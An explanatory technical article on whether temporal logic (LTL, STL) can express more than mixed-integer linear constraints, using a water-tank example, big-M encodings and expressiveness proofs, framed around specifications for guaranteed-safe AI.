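# Does temporal logic express more than linear constraints? Specification languages, mixed-integer encodings and guaranteed-safe AI

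## What does it mean to ask whether temporal logic says more than linear constraints?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not", so an engineer can turn "the level stays low until the valve opens" into a formula with an exact meaning. Linear constraints are an older tool from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, which describes an acceptable plan by a list of linear inequalities, often with some variables that may only be 0 or 1. A program called a solver then searches for numbers that satisfy the whole list, and either finds a plan or reports that none exists.

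The two appear together in proposals to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name guaranteed-safe AI for a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. This guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. If an AI system controls a water tank, for example, the model could be equations for how the water level responds to the inflow and the valve, and the specification could be a rule about the level and the valve. The verifier could then be a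 program that proves the controller never breaks the rule in any course of events the equations allow.

A specification needs a language, and temporal logic is a common candidate. Dalrymple and colleagues mention probabilistic computation tree logic, a temporal logic with probabilities, in the same sentence as conjunctions of linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching given states. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries".

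An operations researcher can object that temporal logic is just a notation. Once the number of time steps is fixed, software can translate a temporal formula over linear conditions into linear inequalities with 0-1 variables. The solver receives only those inequalities, so they must achieve everything the formula did, and planners were writing such inequalities long before anyone proposed them for AI safety. On this view, a safety case gains nothing from temporal logic that a good scheduling model lacks.

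The objection is right that temporal logic formulas can be translated into mixed-integer linear constraints. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, automated the translation for arbitrary formulas over linear conditions. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, call mixed-integer linear programming the dominant way to construct plans from such formulas today. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) uses the same step for autonomous systems guided by a large language model. A broader objection doubts that formal verification is practical for AI safety at all. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that today's drones come without proofs that they cannot crash,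 and infers that such proofs are far from practical. The operations researcher can accept that such proofs are achievable and still ask what temporal logic contributes to them.

### Trajectories, predicates and constraints

A trajectory is the sequence of system states x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on, where each state is a list of real numbers. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) follows common practice in treating trajectories as infinite, but a plan is finite. The horizon N is the last time step that a specification or plan covers. A predicate is a linear inequality on the state at one time step, such as "level at most 8". Some authors also allow nonlinear conditions, but the operations researcher's objection is strongest when predicates are linear.

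The solutions to a finite list of linear inequalities on real variables form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces such as a cube or a wedge. Every polyhedron is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. So if two plans satisfy the list, their average does too.

Mixed-integer constraints relax that restriction. They have the form A x + B z ≤ c, where x is a list of real variables, z is a list of integer variables (here nearly always 0 or 1), and A, B and c contain fixed numbers. Kurtz and Lin (2021) use this form in *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*. Each choice of z gives a polyhedron in x, so all the choices together give a union of finitely many polyhedra, which can have dents, holes and separate pieces. In this dispute, "linear constraints" includes constraints with these binary variables.

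### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the valve is open". Let φ and ψ stand for any two formulas. At a step t of an infinite sequence:

- "always φ" is true when φ is true at t and at every later step;
- "eventually φ" is true when φ is true at t or at some later step;
- "φ until ψ" is true when ψ is true at some step k, equal to t or later, and φ is true at every step from t up to but not including k.

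"Until" is stricter here than in ordinary English. "I will wait until she comes" can be true even if she never comes, but "φ until ψ" is false if ψ never becomes true, however long φ holds. If ψ is already true at step t, the formula is true whether or not φ is.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced, replaces the propositions with predicates on real-valued signals and puts time bounds on the operators. With whole-number bounds a and b, and again at step t:

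- "always φ within a to b" is true when φ is true at every step from t + a to t + b;
- "eventually φ within a to b" is true when φ is true at one or more of those steps;
- "φ until ψ within a to b" is true when ψ is true at some step k from t + a to t + b, and φ is true at every step from t up to but not including k.

When operators are nested, their upper bounds add up. In an example from Raman and colleagues, a requirement says that at every time from 0 to 10, a condition must hold at some point between 1 and 6 time units later. A trajectory that reaches time 16 is long enough to determine whether the requirement is met. A finite horizon suffices for any formula whose operators all have finite bounds.

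STL also has a quantitative reading, which assigns a trajectory a number for the margin by which it satisfies a formula. For example, a level of 7 satisfies "level at most 8" with a margin of 1. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin among their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. The true-or-false reading is enough to determine which trajectories are acceptable, though. Under that reading, as Raman and colleagues remark, STL over sampled signals is formally equivalent to LTL once one replaces clock times with step numbers and predicates with true-or-false variables.

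### A tank with a relief valve

For example, a tank might have a level h between 0 and 12 and a relief valve whose opening v is between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open). The specification is "h at most 8 until v reaches 1, within steps 0 to 3". This requires that for some k from 0 to 3, v_k is at least 1 and h_j is at most 8 for every j before k. The horizon is 3, so a trajectory consists of four levels and four valve openings. The valve must open fully at some step, so a trajectory with the level at 5 and the valve shut throughout violates the specification. From the step at which the valve is fully open, the specification no longer limits the level.

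Linear inequalities on the levels and openings alone cannot express this formula. With the level at 7 throughout, a plan that fully opens the valve only at step 0 satisfies the formula, and so does a plan that fully opens it only at step 1. Their average leaves the valve half open at steps 0 and 1 and shut afterwards, so the opening never reaches 1 and the average violates the formula. The acceptable trajectories therefore do not form a convex set, and no polyhedron matches them. "Always h at most 8 within 0 to 3", however, can be written as four inequalities. If "linear constraints" excluded binary variables, this example would be enough to show that temporal logic expresses more.

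The tank also exposes a disagreement about what "until" means. Consider this trajectory:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level h | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Valve opening v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h at most 8? | yes | yes | no | no |
| v at least 1? | no | no | yes | no |

The valve reaches 1 only at step 2, so k must be 2. The level is 7 at both earlier steps, so the trajectory passes. Kurtz and Lin, in the 2021 paper, define until in this exclusive way, requiring the first condition only up to step k − 1. Smith and Leahy also require it at step k. Under that inclusive definition the same trajectory fails, because h_2 is 9 and would have to be at most 8. The level rose past 8 and the valve opened between steps 1 and 2, but the samples do not record which happened first, so they do not show which definition fits the tank better.

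The same researchers sometimes use both versions. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, switched to the inclusive version within months of their earlier paper (and printed the definition with the two conditions swapped, probably by mistake). Raman and colleagues have both versions in one paper. Their formal definition is inclusive, but their verbal explanation requires the first condition only before the switch. Their automatic translation matches the explanation, apart from an extra requirement on the first condition at step 0. Their predicates are strict inequalities, so for a valve that cannot open beyond 1, one would first have to write "v above 0.99" or similar. With that change, their constraints accept the tank trajectory even though their definition rejects it, so an engineer who read only the definition could receive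 a plan that it forbids.

Papers also differ on when the first condition starts to apply. Suppose the valve has to open within steps 2 to 3, the levels are 9, 9, 7, 7, and the valve is fully open only at step 3. The 2021 definition rejects this trajectory because the level is too high at the start. The definitions of Smith and Leahy and of the 2022 paper accept it because the level matters only from step 2. This difference disappears in the tank formula because its interval begins at 0.

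These versions of until are equally expressive. Strengthening the second condition to "v at least 1 and h at most 8" turns the exclusive version into the inclusive one. The inclusive version can express the exclusive one as "either the valve is fully open now, or h is at most 8 up to and including a step whose successor has the valve fully open". Authors who define until differently can therefore describe the same sets of trajectories, although they use the same words for different sets. From here on, "until" has its exclusive meaning unless a source's own definition is at issue.

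### Four senses of "express more"

The most mathematical sense of the question concerns sets of trajectories. Over a fixed horizon, a formula describes the set of trajectories that satisfy it. A system of mixed-integer constraints also describes a set, if a trajectory counts as acceptable whenever some choice of the binary variables satisfies the constraints. One language is more expressive than another if it can describe a set that the other cannot. The translation by Raman and colleagues shows that, over a fixed horizon and with linear predicates, constraints can describe every set that a formula can. The converse is a separate question, and constraints may well be able to describe sets that no formula can.

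Length is a separate question from expressiveness. If the tank's deadline moves from step 3 to step 300, only one number in the formula changes, but the constraint system grows. The translation by Raman and colleagues gives each predicate a binary variable at each time step, so the original tank needs 8 binaries and the longer one needs 602. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) says the main drawback of the approach is that the constraint system grows with the complexity of the formula, the fineness of the time steps and the length of the trajectory. A fair comparison sets the formula beside the constraints as operations researchers usually write them, in one line with an index t that runs from 0 to 300, which a modelling language expands. The gap in length is then much smaller, at least for a formula as simple as this one.

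A single specification may also have to cover every horizon. Without its time bounds, "h at most 8 until v reaches 1" has a definite meaning on trajectories of any length, including infinite ones. A constraint system for the tank contains only the variables h_0 to h_3, so it places no condition on step 4, and a longer horizon requires a new system. The operations researcher's argument began with "fix the number of time steps", so it does not apply where nobody can fix that number in advance. The sampling rate raises a milder version of this problem. Raman and colleagues prefer STL to LTL partly because a specification in real time should not depend on how often the controller samples the system. If the engineers move from ten-minute to one-minute samples, a 30-minute deadline stays the same in the specification, but the constraints that encode it must cover 30 steps instead of 3.

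Finally, two descriptions of the same set can differ in how easily people can write them without error, read them, combine them with another team's requirements, or give them to an auditor. Raman and colleagues built their translation because earlier work on aircraft electrical loads had turned STL-like requirements into constraints by hand, a process they call "cumbersome and problem-specific". This sense may matter most for AI safety. Ammann expects that as machines take over finding and checking proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans still have to understand and audit. The formula "h at most 8 until v reaches 1" is much easier to read than a page of inequalities, but two competent readers can agree on every word of it and still disagree about whether the tank trajectory's level of 9 at step 2 is allowed. With the inequalities, they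 could check whether opening the valve at step 2 also requires h_2 to be at most 8.

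## How does a temporal formula over a fixed horizon become linear constraints?

The translation needs binary variables because the trajectories that satisfy the tank formula do not form a convex set. A and B are a second pair of acceptable trajectories whose average fails, this time on the level as well as the valve:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: valve opening | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
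| A: level | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B: valve opening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: level | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Midpoint: valve opening | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint: level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

In A the valve is fully open at step 0, so the formula never limits the level. In B the level stays at 8 until the valve opens at step 3. In the midpoint the valve is never more than half open, and the level is above 8 from the start. If A and B both satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does the midpoint, even if the inequalities include extra real-valued variables. Averaging the values of those variables that work for A and B gives values that work for the midpoint.

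Some formulas need no binary variables. Raman and colleagues prove that a formula built only from linear predicates, their negations, "and" and "always" adds only convex constraints. If the rest of the planning problem is linear, a linear program then finds the plan in polynomial time. Non-convexity comes from "or", which can be implicit in other operators. "Eventually" is an "or" over time steps, and so is the choice of k in "until". In an example from *Optimal Control of Mixed Logical Dynamical Systems with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Karaman, Sanfelice and Frazzoli, 2008), a vehicle must eventually visit two rectangles and always stay out of a third. Staying out of a rectangle means being to its left, to its right, above it or below it, so this "always" contains a four-way "or" at every time step.

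### The tank formula in full

In the tank formula, the "or" ranges over the step k at which the valve is fully open. Each candidate step gets a binary variable, z_0 to z_3, and the one that equals 1 marks the step on which the plan relies. Together with the tank's physical limits (levels from 0 to 12, openings from 0 to 1), the following constraints encode the formula:

- z_0 + z_1 + z_2 + z_3 = 1
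- v_k ≥ z_k, for k = 0, 1, 2, 3
- h_0 ≤ 8 + 4(1 − z_1 − z_2 − z_3)
- h_1 ≤ 8 + 4(1 − z_2 − z_3)
- h_2 ≤ 8 + 4(1 − z_3)

Each level h_j is at most 8 + 4(1 − the sum of z_k over all k greater than j). For j = 3 the sum is empty, so the limit is 12. A limit of 12 excludes nothing because no level exceeds 12, so the constant 4 is large enough. Operations researchers call these "big-M" constraints, where M is the constant that switches a limit off.

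In the trajectory from the previous section, the levels are 7, 7, 9, 9 and the valve is fully open only at step 2. The constraints v_k ≥ z_k force z_0, z_1 and z_3 to be 0, so z_2 must be 1. The limits become h_0 ≤ 8, h_1 ≤ 8 and h_2 ≤ 12. The levels 7, 7 and 9 satisfy them, so the encoding accepts the trajectory.

Now suppose the levels are 7, 9, 7, 7 and the valve is fully open at steps 2 and 3. This trajectory violates the formula, because the level passes 8 at step 1 with the valve still shut. A trajectory counts as acceptable if any choice of binaries works, so the check has to cover every choice. The constraints on the valve leave two, z_2 = 1 and z_3 = 1. Either one gives h_1 ≤ 8, but h_1 is 9, so the encoding rejects the trajectory. (Under the choice z_2 = 1, z_3 is 0 although the valve is open at step 3. In this encoding a binary of 0 carries no information.)

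These constraints encode the exclusive meaning of until. The limit on h_2 contains only z_3, so it does not apply if the valve opens at step 2. To encode the inclusive meaning, an engineer would sum over k ≥ j instead of k > j.

Solvers mostly handle such constraints by branch and bound. They first let the binaries take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easier linear program called the relaxation. Then they fix binaries to 0 or 1 one after another, and discard a branch when its relaxation has no solution or its best objective value is worse than that of a plan already found. The midpoint of A and B satisfies the relaxed tank constraints with z_0 = z_3 = 0.5, which gives a limit of exactly 10 at steps 0 to 2, so only the requirement that the binaries be whole numbers excludes it.

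No other encoding of the tank formula has a tighter relaxation. Each of the four cases limits every level and opening separately, and one can check from this that the relaxation accepts only averages of acceptable trajectories, which any relaxation must accept. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques* (Vielma, 2012) calls such a formulation sharp. Big-M constraints are often looser. *Balas formulation for the union of polytopes is optimal* (Conforti, Di Summa and Faenza, 2017) compares them with a formulation that uses a separate copy of the variables for each polyhedron and is sharp for every union of bounded polyhedra. The paper proves that for some pairs of polyhedra, the number of extra variables in a sharp formulation of reasonable size must grow at least in proportion to the dimension.

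### One truth variable for each subformula and step

Writing the tank constraints took some thought about what k stands for, but Karaman and colleagues described a mechanical method that works for any LTL formula over a finite horizon. Earlier work had usually converted the formula into an automaton and the physical system into a finite model, then searched the two together. *Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wolff and Murray, 2013) also encodes LTL directly as constraints, to avoid the heavy computation needed to build the finite model. Raman and colleagues extended the approach to STL.

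A subformula is a part of a formula that is itself a formula. The method gives every subformula a variable at every time step, equal to 1 if the subformula is true there and 0 if it is false. Linear constraints tie each variable to the variables of its parts:

- **Predicate:** a pair of big-M constraints forces the variable to 1 when the inequality holds and to 0 when it fails.
- **Not φ:** the variable equals 1 minus the variable for φ.
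- **And, with m parts:** the variable is at most each part's variable, and at least their sum minus (m − 1).
- **Or:** the variable is at least each part's variable, and at most their sum.
- **Always and eventually:** these are "and" and "or" over the steps in the interval.
- **φ until ψ:** this is true at step t if ψ is true at t, or if φ is true at t and the whole until formula is true at t + 1. At the last step it is true only if ψ is.

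A final constraint sets the variable for the whole formula at step 0 to 1. Only the predicate variables have to be binary, because once they are 0 or 1, the inequalities fix the value of every formula variable built from them. For example, if all three parts of an "and" are true, its variable is at most 1 and at least 3 − 2 = 1. If one part is false, the variable is at most 0.

Here are the truth variables for the two tank trajectories checked above. The rule for until applies directly because the tank's deadline is also the horizon. The values are easiest to fill in backwards from step 3.

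| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 7, 7, 9, 9: h at most 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v at least 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| until formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Levels 7, 9, 7, 7: h at most 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v at least 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| until formula | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With levels 7, 9, 7, 7, the until formula is true from step 2 onwards but false at step 1, where the valve is shut and the level is too high. The valve is also shut at step 0, so the formula is true there only if it is true at step 1. It is not, so the variable at step 0 is 0 and the final constraint fails.

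This generality makes the constraint system larger than it has to be. Raman and colleagues tested a formula requiring one signal to stay above 0.1 for the first 0.1 seconds, with a sample every 0.025 seconds. Five inequalities express this, one for each sample. Their software generated 154 constraints over a horizon of 30 steps, although the solver needed only 0.007 seconds for them. (Nested operators make such systems grow further.)

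The same recursion can compute the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula, using additional binary variables to select the smallest or largest margin among the formula's parts. The solver can then look for the plan with the largest margin, but this can take much longer. On the most deeply nested formula that Raman and colleagues tried, the solver took 0.2 seconds with the true-or-false encoding and 239 seconds with the margin encoding.

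Because the method is mechanical, a mistake in one rule also affects every formula that uses it. Karaman and colleagues define until in the exclusive way (once a misprinted index is corrected), but their printed constraints also require the first condition at the step of the switch, unless the switch happens immediately. On the trajectory with levels 7, 7, 9, 9, their variable for the until formula is 0 at step 0, although the formula is true by their definition. The paper by Raman and colleagues has the opposite mismatch. Changing a few indices repairs either paper, but since such errors appear in two of the founding papers on this encoding, an engineer should not assume that a translation preserves a formula's meaning just because software produced it.

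### The reduction as a theorem

**Theorem.** If a formula over a fixed horizon contains no negation and all its predicates are linear inequalities of the form "at most" or "at least", then the trajectories that satisfy it form a finite union of polyhedra. If every state variable is also bounded above and below, linear inequalities with binary variables can describe this set exactly.

Leaving out "not" loses little. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) notes that any STL formula has an equivalent without negation. One can move each "not" inwards, for example by turning "not always φ" into "eventually not φ", until it reaches a predicate and reverses the inequality. The reversed inequality is strict, though, and the theorem does not cover strict inequalities.

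*Proof of the first claim.* Over a fixed horizon, "always" becomes a finite "and", "eventually" becomes a finite "or", and "until" becomes an "or" over the possible switching steps. The resulting formula joins predicates at particular steps with "and" and "or". Multiplying it out, like a(b + c) in algebra, gives a finite list of alternatives. Each alternative is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, so it describes a polyhedron. The tank has four alternatives, one for each k. Alternative k requires v_k to be at least 1 and h_j to be at most 8 for every j before k.

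*Proof of the second claim.* Jeroslow and Lowe (1984), in *Modelling with integer variables*, characterised the sets that mixed-integer linear constraints can describe. Hooker (2008), in *A Principled Approach to MILP Modeling*, states that when the integer variables are binary, such constraints can describe a set exactly when it is a union of finitely many polyhedra with the same recession cone. The recession cone of a polyhedron is the set of directions in which one can travel forever from any of its points without leaving it. For a non-empty bounded polyhedron, this cone contains only the zero vector. If every state variable is bounded, all the non-empty polyhedra in the union therefore have the same recession cone, and the claim follows.

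Fixing the binaries z in A x + B z ≤ c leaves A x ≤ c − B z, a polyhedron in x. Changing z changes only the right-hand side, which can shift the polyhedron's faces but not tilt them. The recession cones must therefore agree, since each consists of the directions d with A d ≤ 0. They still agree when the encoding has extra real-valued variables.

In the other direction, a union of bounded polyhedra A_k x ≤ b_k can be encoded by giving each polyhedron a binary variable y_k, requiring these variables to sum to 1, and imposing A_k x ≤ b_k + M_k(1 − y_k). For each inequality, Hooker sets the entry of M_k to the largest amount by which a point in any other polyhedron can violate it, which is finite because the polyhedra are bounded. The tank encoding uses this method and then combines the limits on the same level.

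The boundedness condition would fail if the tank had no top. A trajectory with the valve fully open at step 0 could then have any level at that step, however high, while a trajectory in which the valve opens only later could not. Some polyhedra in the union would extend forever in the direction of increasing h_0 and others would not, so no linear system with binaries could describe the set. In the encoding above, any number that replaced the 4 would rule out some acceptable levels. Hooker gives an example from operations research, where a factory pays a fixed charge only if it produces anything. Without a cap on production, the standard model also accepts plans that produce without paying the charge, and adding a cap fixes this.

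A temporal formula over unbounded variables can therefore describe a set that linear constraints with binary variables cannot. Bilevel programs, in which some variables must solve an inner optimisation problem, do not have this limit. *Mixed-integer bilevel representability* (2018) shows that they can describe any finite union of polyhedra. The limit hardly matters for physical systems, since engineers can nearly always bound levels, speeds and temperatures.

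The proof's method is often impractical, because multiplying out can produce an enormous list. "Always (h at most 4 or h at least 6) within 0 to 99" has 2^100 alternatives, while the recursive method needs only 200 binaries. But the proof does connect temporal logic to operations research, where Hooker advises modellers to start by writing their problem as an "or" of linear systems and then derive the inequalities from that. Modellers who follow this advice already use "and" and "or". Over a fixed horizon, temporal logic adds operators that generate long chains of them across time steps.

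### Strict inequalities

Linear constraints with binaries cannot exactly describe some formulas with strict inequalities, such as "eventually h above 8". The constraints define a finite union of polyhedra, which is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. Trajectories whose highest levels are 8.1, 8.01, 8.001 and so on all satisfy the formula, but the trajectory they approach, whose highest level is 8, does not. Because the union is closed, any such constraints satisfied by the whole sequence are also satisfied by its limit.

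Strict inequalities can also enter a specification unnoticed. "Whenever the level is above 8, the valve is fully open" means "always (h at most 8 or v at least 1)". Both inequalities are non-strict, so the theorem applies. Changing "above 8" to "at least 8" gives "always (h below 8 or v at least 1)", and the theorem no longer applies because "h below 8" is strict.

One remedy is to treat "below 8" as "at most 8", which adds the boundary to the acceptable set. Kurtz and Lin, in their 2022 paper, allow only non-strict predicates and no "not", so they need no further correction. Raman and colleagues keep strict predicates and use a small margin ε. For "h below 8", with a binary z, their constraints are:

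- 8 − h ≤ M z − ε
- h − 8 ≤ M(1 − z) − ε

The level must be at most 8 − ε if z is 1 and at least 8 + ε if z is 0. The constraints therefore forbid any level strictly between 8 − ε and 8 + ε, even at steps where the formula does not limit the level. For example, if the valve is fully open at step 0 and the level is exactly 8 at step 2, the tank formula holds but the constraints have no solution. Karaman and colleagues use a similar method, but their forbidden strip lies just outside the boundary. Its width, as a fraction of the threshold, is M times ε, so a larger M than necessary widens the strip.

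Every plan that satisfies these constraints also satisfies the formula. A report that no plan exists is less reliable, because the only acceptable plans may run through the forbidden strip. This is unlikely in a real tank if ε is small, since a sensor could hardly detect the difference. The solver's numerical tolerance adds further uncertainty that an auditor has to consider.

### The encoding in current use

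A planning method is sound if every plan it returns satisfies the formula, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Eighteen years after the paper by Karaman and colleagues, Smith and Leahy still describe mixed-integer linear programming as the state of the art for sound and complete planning from STL formulas. They tested an alternative that uses a satisfiability-modulo-theories solver on teams of robots that move between regions of a map. Such a solver accepts "and" and "or" between arithmetic conditions directly, so it needs no big-M constants. Their translation still replaces each temporal operator with conditions on individual time steps, as the mixed-integer encoding does. The alternative was 50 to 96 per cent faster than the mixed-integer encoding on the open-source solver SCIP, but slower than the same encoding on the commercial solver Gurobi.

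## What can linear constraints say that a temporal formula cannot?

Suppose a pump feeds the tank and uses u_0 kilowatt-hours of energy at step 0 and u_1 at step 1. It may use at most 1 kilowatt-hour over the two steps. The linear constraint is u_0 + u_1 ≤ 1, with u_0 and u_1 non-negative. It needs no binary variables, but no standard STL formula over the signal u describes the same set of trajectories.

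The obstacle is that each predicate concerns a single time step. "u at most 0.6" can apply at step 0 or step 1, but it cannot link the two. Multiplying out a formula over a fixed horizon therefore gives a list of alternatives, each with a separate condition for each step. The trajectories that satisfy one alternative form a product set, because any state that meets the condition at step 0 can be combined with any state that meets the condition at step 1. For one signal over two steps, a product of intervals is a rectangle, possibly without some of its edges, and the formula describes a finite union of rectangles. The budget describes a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

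### The triangle argument

**Claim.** No finite union of rectangles equals the triangle.

*Proof.* Suppose some finite union of rectangles equals the triangle. The triangle's sloping edge, where u_0 + u_1 = 1, has infinitely many points, so at least one rectangle contains two of them, (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b), with a < b. That rectangle allows b at step 0 and 1 − a at step 1, so it also contains (b, 1 − a). But b + (1 − a) = 1 + (b − a) > 1, so this point lies outside the triangle, which contradicts the assumption.

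For example, a formula with an alternative that accepts both (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4) also accepts (0.6, 0.7), which uses 1.3 kilowatt-hours.

The proof uses nothing about the conditions at each step except that they are separate. Nonlinear predicates do not help, and neither do strict inequalities or "not". Since mixed-integer constraints can encode every formula with non-strict linear predicates over bounded signals, they describe strictly more sets than such formulas do. (Integer variables that are not binary widen the gap only for unbounded signals. In the version of Jeroslow and Lowe's theorem that Basu, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed-integer linear representability, disjunctions, and Chvátal functions*, quote, such variables can repeat a pattern forever, as in "the batch size is a multiple of 5".)

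A temporal formula can approximate the triangle with nine rectangles, one for each i from 1 to 9, that allow u_0 up to i/10 and u_1 up to 1 − i/10. Every plan in these rectangles stays within the budget, and the only plans left out use more than 0.9 kilowatt-hours. For a budget over 24 steps, however, the same construction takes more than 10^31 boxes for the same accuracy.

Whether a constraint system has an exact STL equivalent is an instance of a question from database research. Mayorov (2023), in *Variable Independence in Linear Real Arithmetic*, asks when a formula can be rewritten as linear conditions that each involve only one group of variables, combined by "and", "or" and "not". If each group holds the variables of one time step, the formulas that can be rewritten this way are exactly those that STL can express over a fixed horizon. The inequalities must be considered together. For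 example, if another requirement fixes u_0 at 0.4, the budget reduces to "u_1 at most 0.6", and STL can express both requirements. Mayorov proves that the general question is coNP-complete, so no algorithm answers it quickly in every case unless P = NP.

### Budgets, averages, rates and counts

Engineers often need requirements that link time steps. Here are four for the tank, where p_t is 1 if the pump runs at step t and 0 if it does not:

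| Requirement | Linear constraint | Standard STL over the same signals |
|---|---|---|
| The pump uses at most 10 kWh in 24 steps | u_0 + … + u_23 ≤ 10 | impossible |
| The level averages at most 8 over any 4 steps | h_t + h_{t+1} + h_{t+2} + h_{t+3} ≤ 32 | impossible |
| The valve opening changes by at most 0.25 per step | −0.25 ≤ v_{t+1} − v_t ≤ 0.25 | impossible |
| The pump runs in at most 3 of 24 steps | p_0 + … + p_23 ≤ 3 | possible, but long |

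The triangle argument also applies to the budget and the average once the values at all but two steps are fixed. The valve limit defines a band around the diagonal, and two points on one edge of the band lead to the same contradiction.

The count is different because p_t has only two values. "At most 3 of 24" means that the pump is off throughout some set of 21 steps, and a formula can list all 2,024 such sets. In general, if every signal has finitely many values, there are finitely many trajectories over a fixed horizon, and a formula can describe any set of them, so the constraint is shorter but no more expressive.

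Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2021), in *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates*, planned a 20-second mission for a robot that monitors two wildlife areas. While in one of them, the robot had to travel at least 2 metres in each direction, which is a sum of speeds over time. To avoid disturbing the animals, it could not accelerate at more than 0.25 metres per second squared in either direction while in the areas, which limits the change in speed between steps. Without either requirement, the solver took 2.3 seconds to find a plan, which cut through a third region at speed. With both, it took 4.5 seconds, and with only the distance requirement it took 15.4 seconds. With only the acceleration limit, it took 1.1 seconds, and the plan routed the robot around the third region.

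### Adding an accumulator to the model

One repair leaves the logic alone and gives the system an extra state variable, an accumulator, that works like an electricity meter:

- s_0 = 0
- s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t

Then s_2 equals u_0 + u_1, and the budget becomes "s is at most 1 at step 2", which is a predicate on a single step. The triangle argument still holds, because the formula describes a product over u_0, u_1 and s_2, and the sloping edge comes from the equation s_2 = u_0 + u_1.

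This takes little extra work for a total over the whole horizon, but a moving window is harder. The energy used between steps t and t + 4 is s_{t+4} − s_t, which again involves two steps. Buyukkocak and colleagues note that STL's syntax and semantics allow such predicates, although they are uncommon. If they are allowed without restriction, temporal formulas can express everything that linear constraints can over a fixed horizon, because every linear inequality is then a predicate and a formula can join any number of them with "or". An engineer who uses only single-step predicates has to store old values in the model instead. The four-step average needs three delayed copies of the level, and a one-minute window sampled every 0.1 milliseconds would need almost 600,000.

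An accumulator also moves part of the requirement out of the formula. The meaning of "s at most 1" depends on the equation for s, so a mistake in that equation can weaken the budget without changing the formula. For example, if the controller makes a new plan every hour and its software resets s to 0 each time, every plan respects the daily budget, but the pump can still exceed it several times over.

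### Extending the logic

The other fix is to add operators or predicates to the logic. Several extensions have "counting" or "cumulative" in their names, but they count different things, and most cannot express the energy budget.

Counting linear temporal logic can require that at least m robots satisfy a formula φ, which Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay write as [φ, m] in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (2018). The position of the temporal operator changes the meaning. "Eventually [in region A, 5]" requires five robots to be in the region at the same step, while "[eventually in region A, 5]" lets them visit at different times. They translate both into integer linear constraints and report a faster method that handles hundreds of identical robots for formulas that only count robots at the same step. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent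 Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) applies the same-step version to robots with random behaviour.

The argument for the new logic is conciseness, and rightly so, since "at least 5 of 100 robots" expands to an "or" over more than 75 million groups of five, which nobody would write out. STL can often avoid this list without any extension. If each robot has a 0-1 variable for being in region A, "at least five robots are there now" means that the sum of these variables is at least 5. The sum runs across robots at one time step, so this inequality is an ordinary predicate.

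Capability temporal logic (CaTL) is a fragment of STL whose basic units are tasks. Smith and Leahy describe a task by its duration, its location, the capabilities it requires and the number of robots. One of their examples requires a robot with an infrared sensor to spend 2 time units in a green region within the first 5 steps. CaTL therefore cannot describe any set that STL cannot, but its vocabulary is closer to the one mission planners use. *An Iterative Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Route Planning with Resource Transportation Uncertainty* (2025) extends the tasks to cargo, with real-valued amounts for divisible resources and whole numbers for the rest, and the extended logic is still a fragment of STL. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (Liu, Leahy and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that is more expressive than CaTL and lets the robots move through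 continuous space.

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator to STL that is true when φ holds for at least a given number of time steps in an interval. The paper's main example comes from the power-grid standard IEEE 1547-2018. In any one-minute window, the voltage that a generator causes may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for a total of at most 1.6 milliseconds. With a sample every 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage may be too high at no more than 16 of 600,000 samples, which need not be consecutive.

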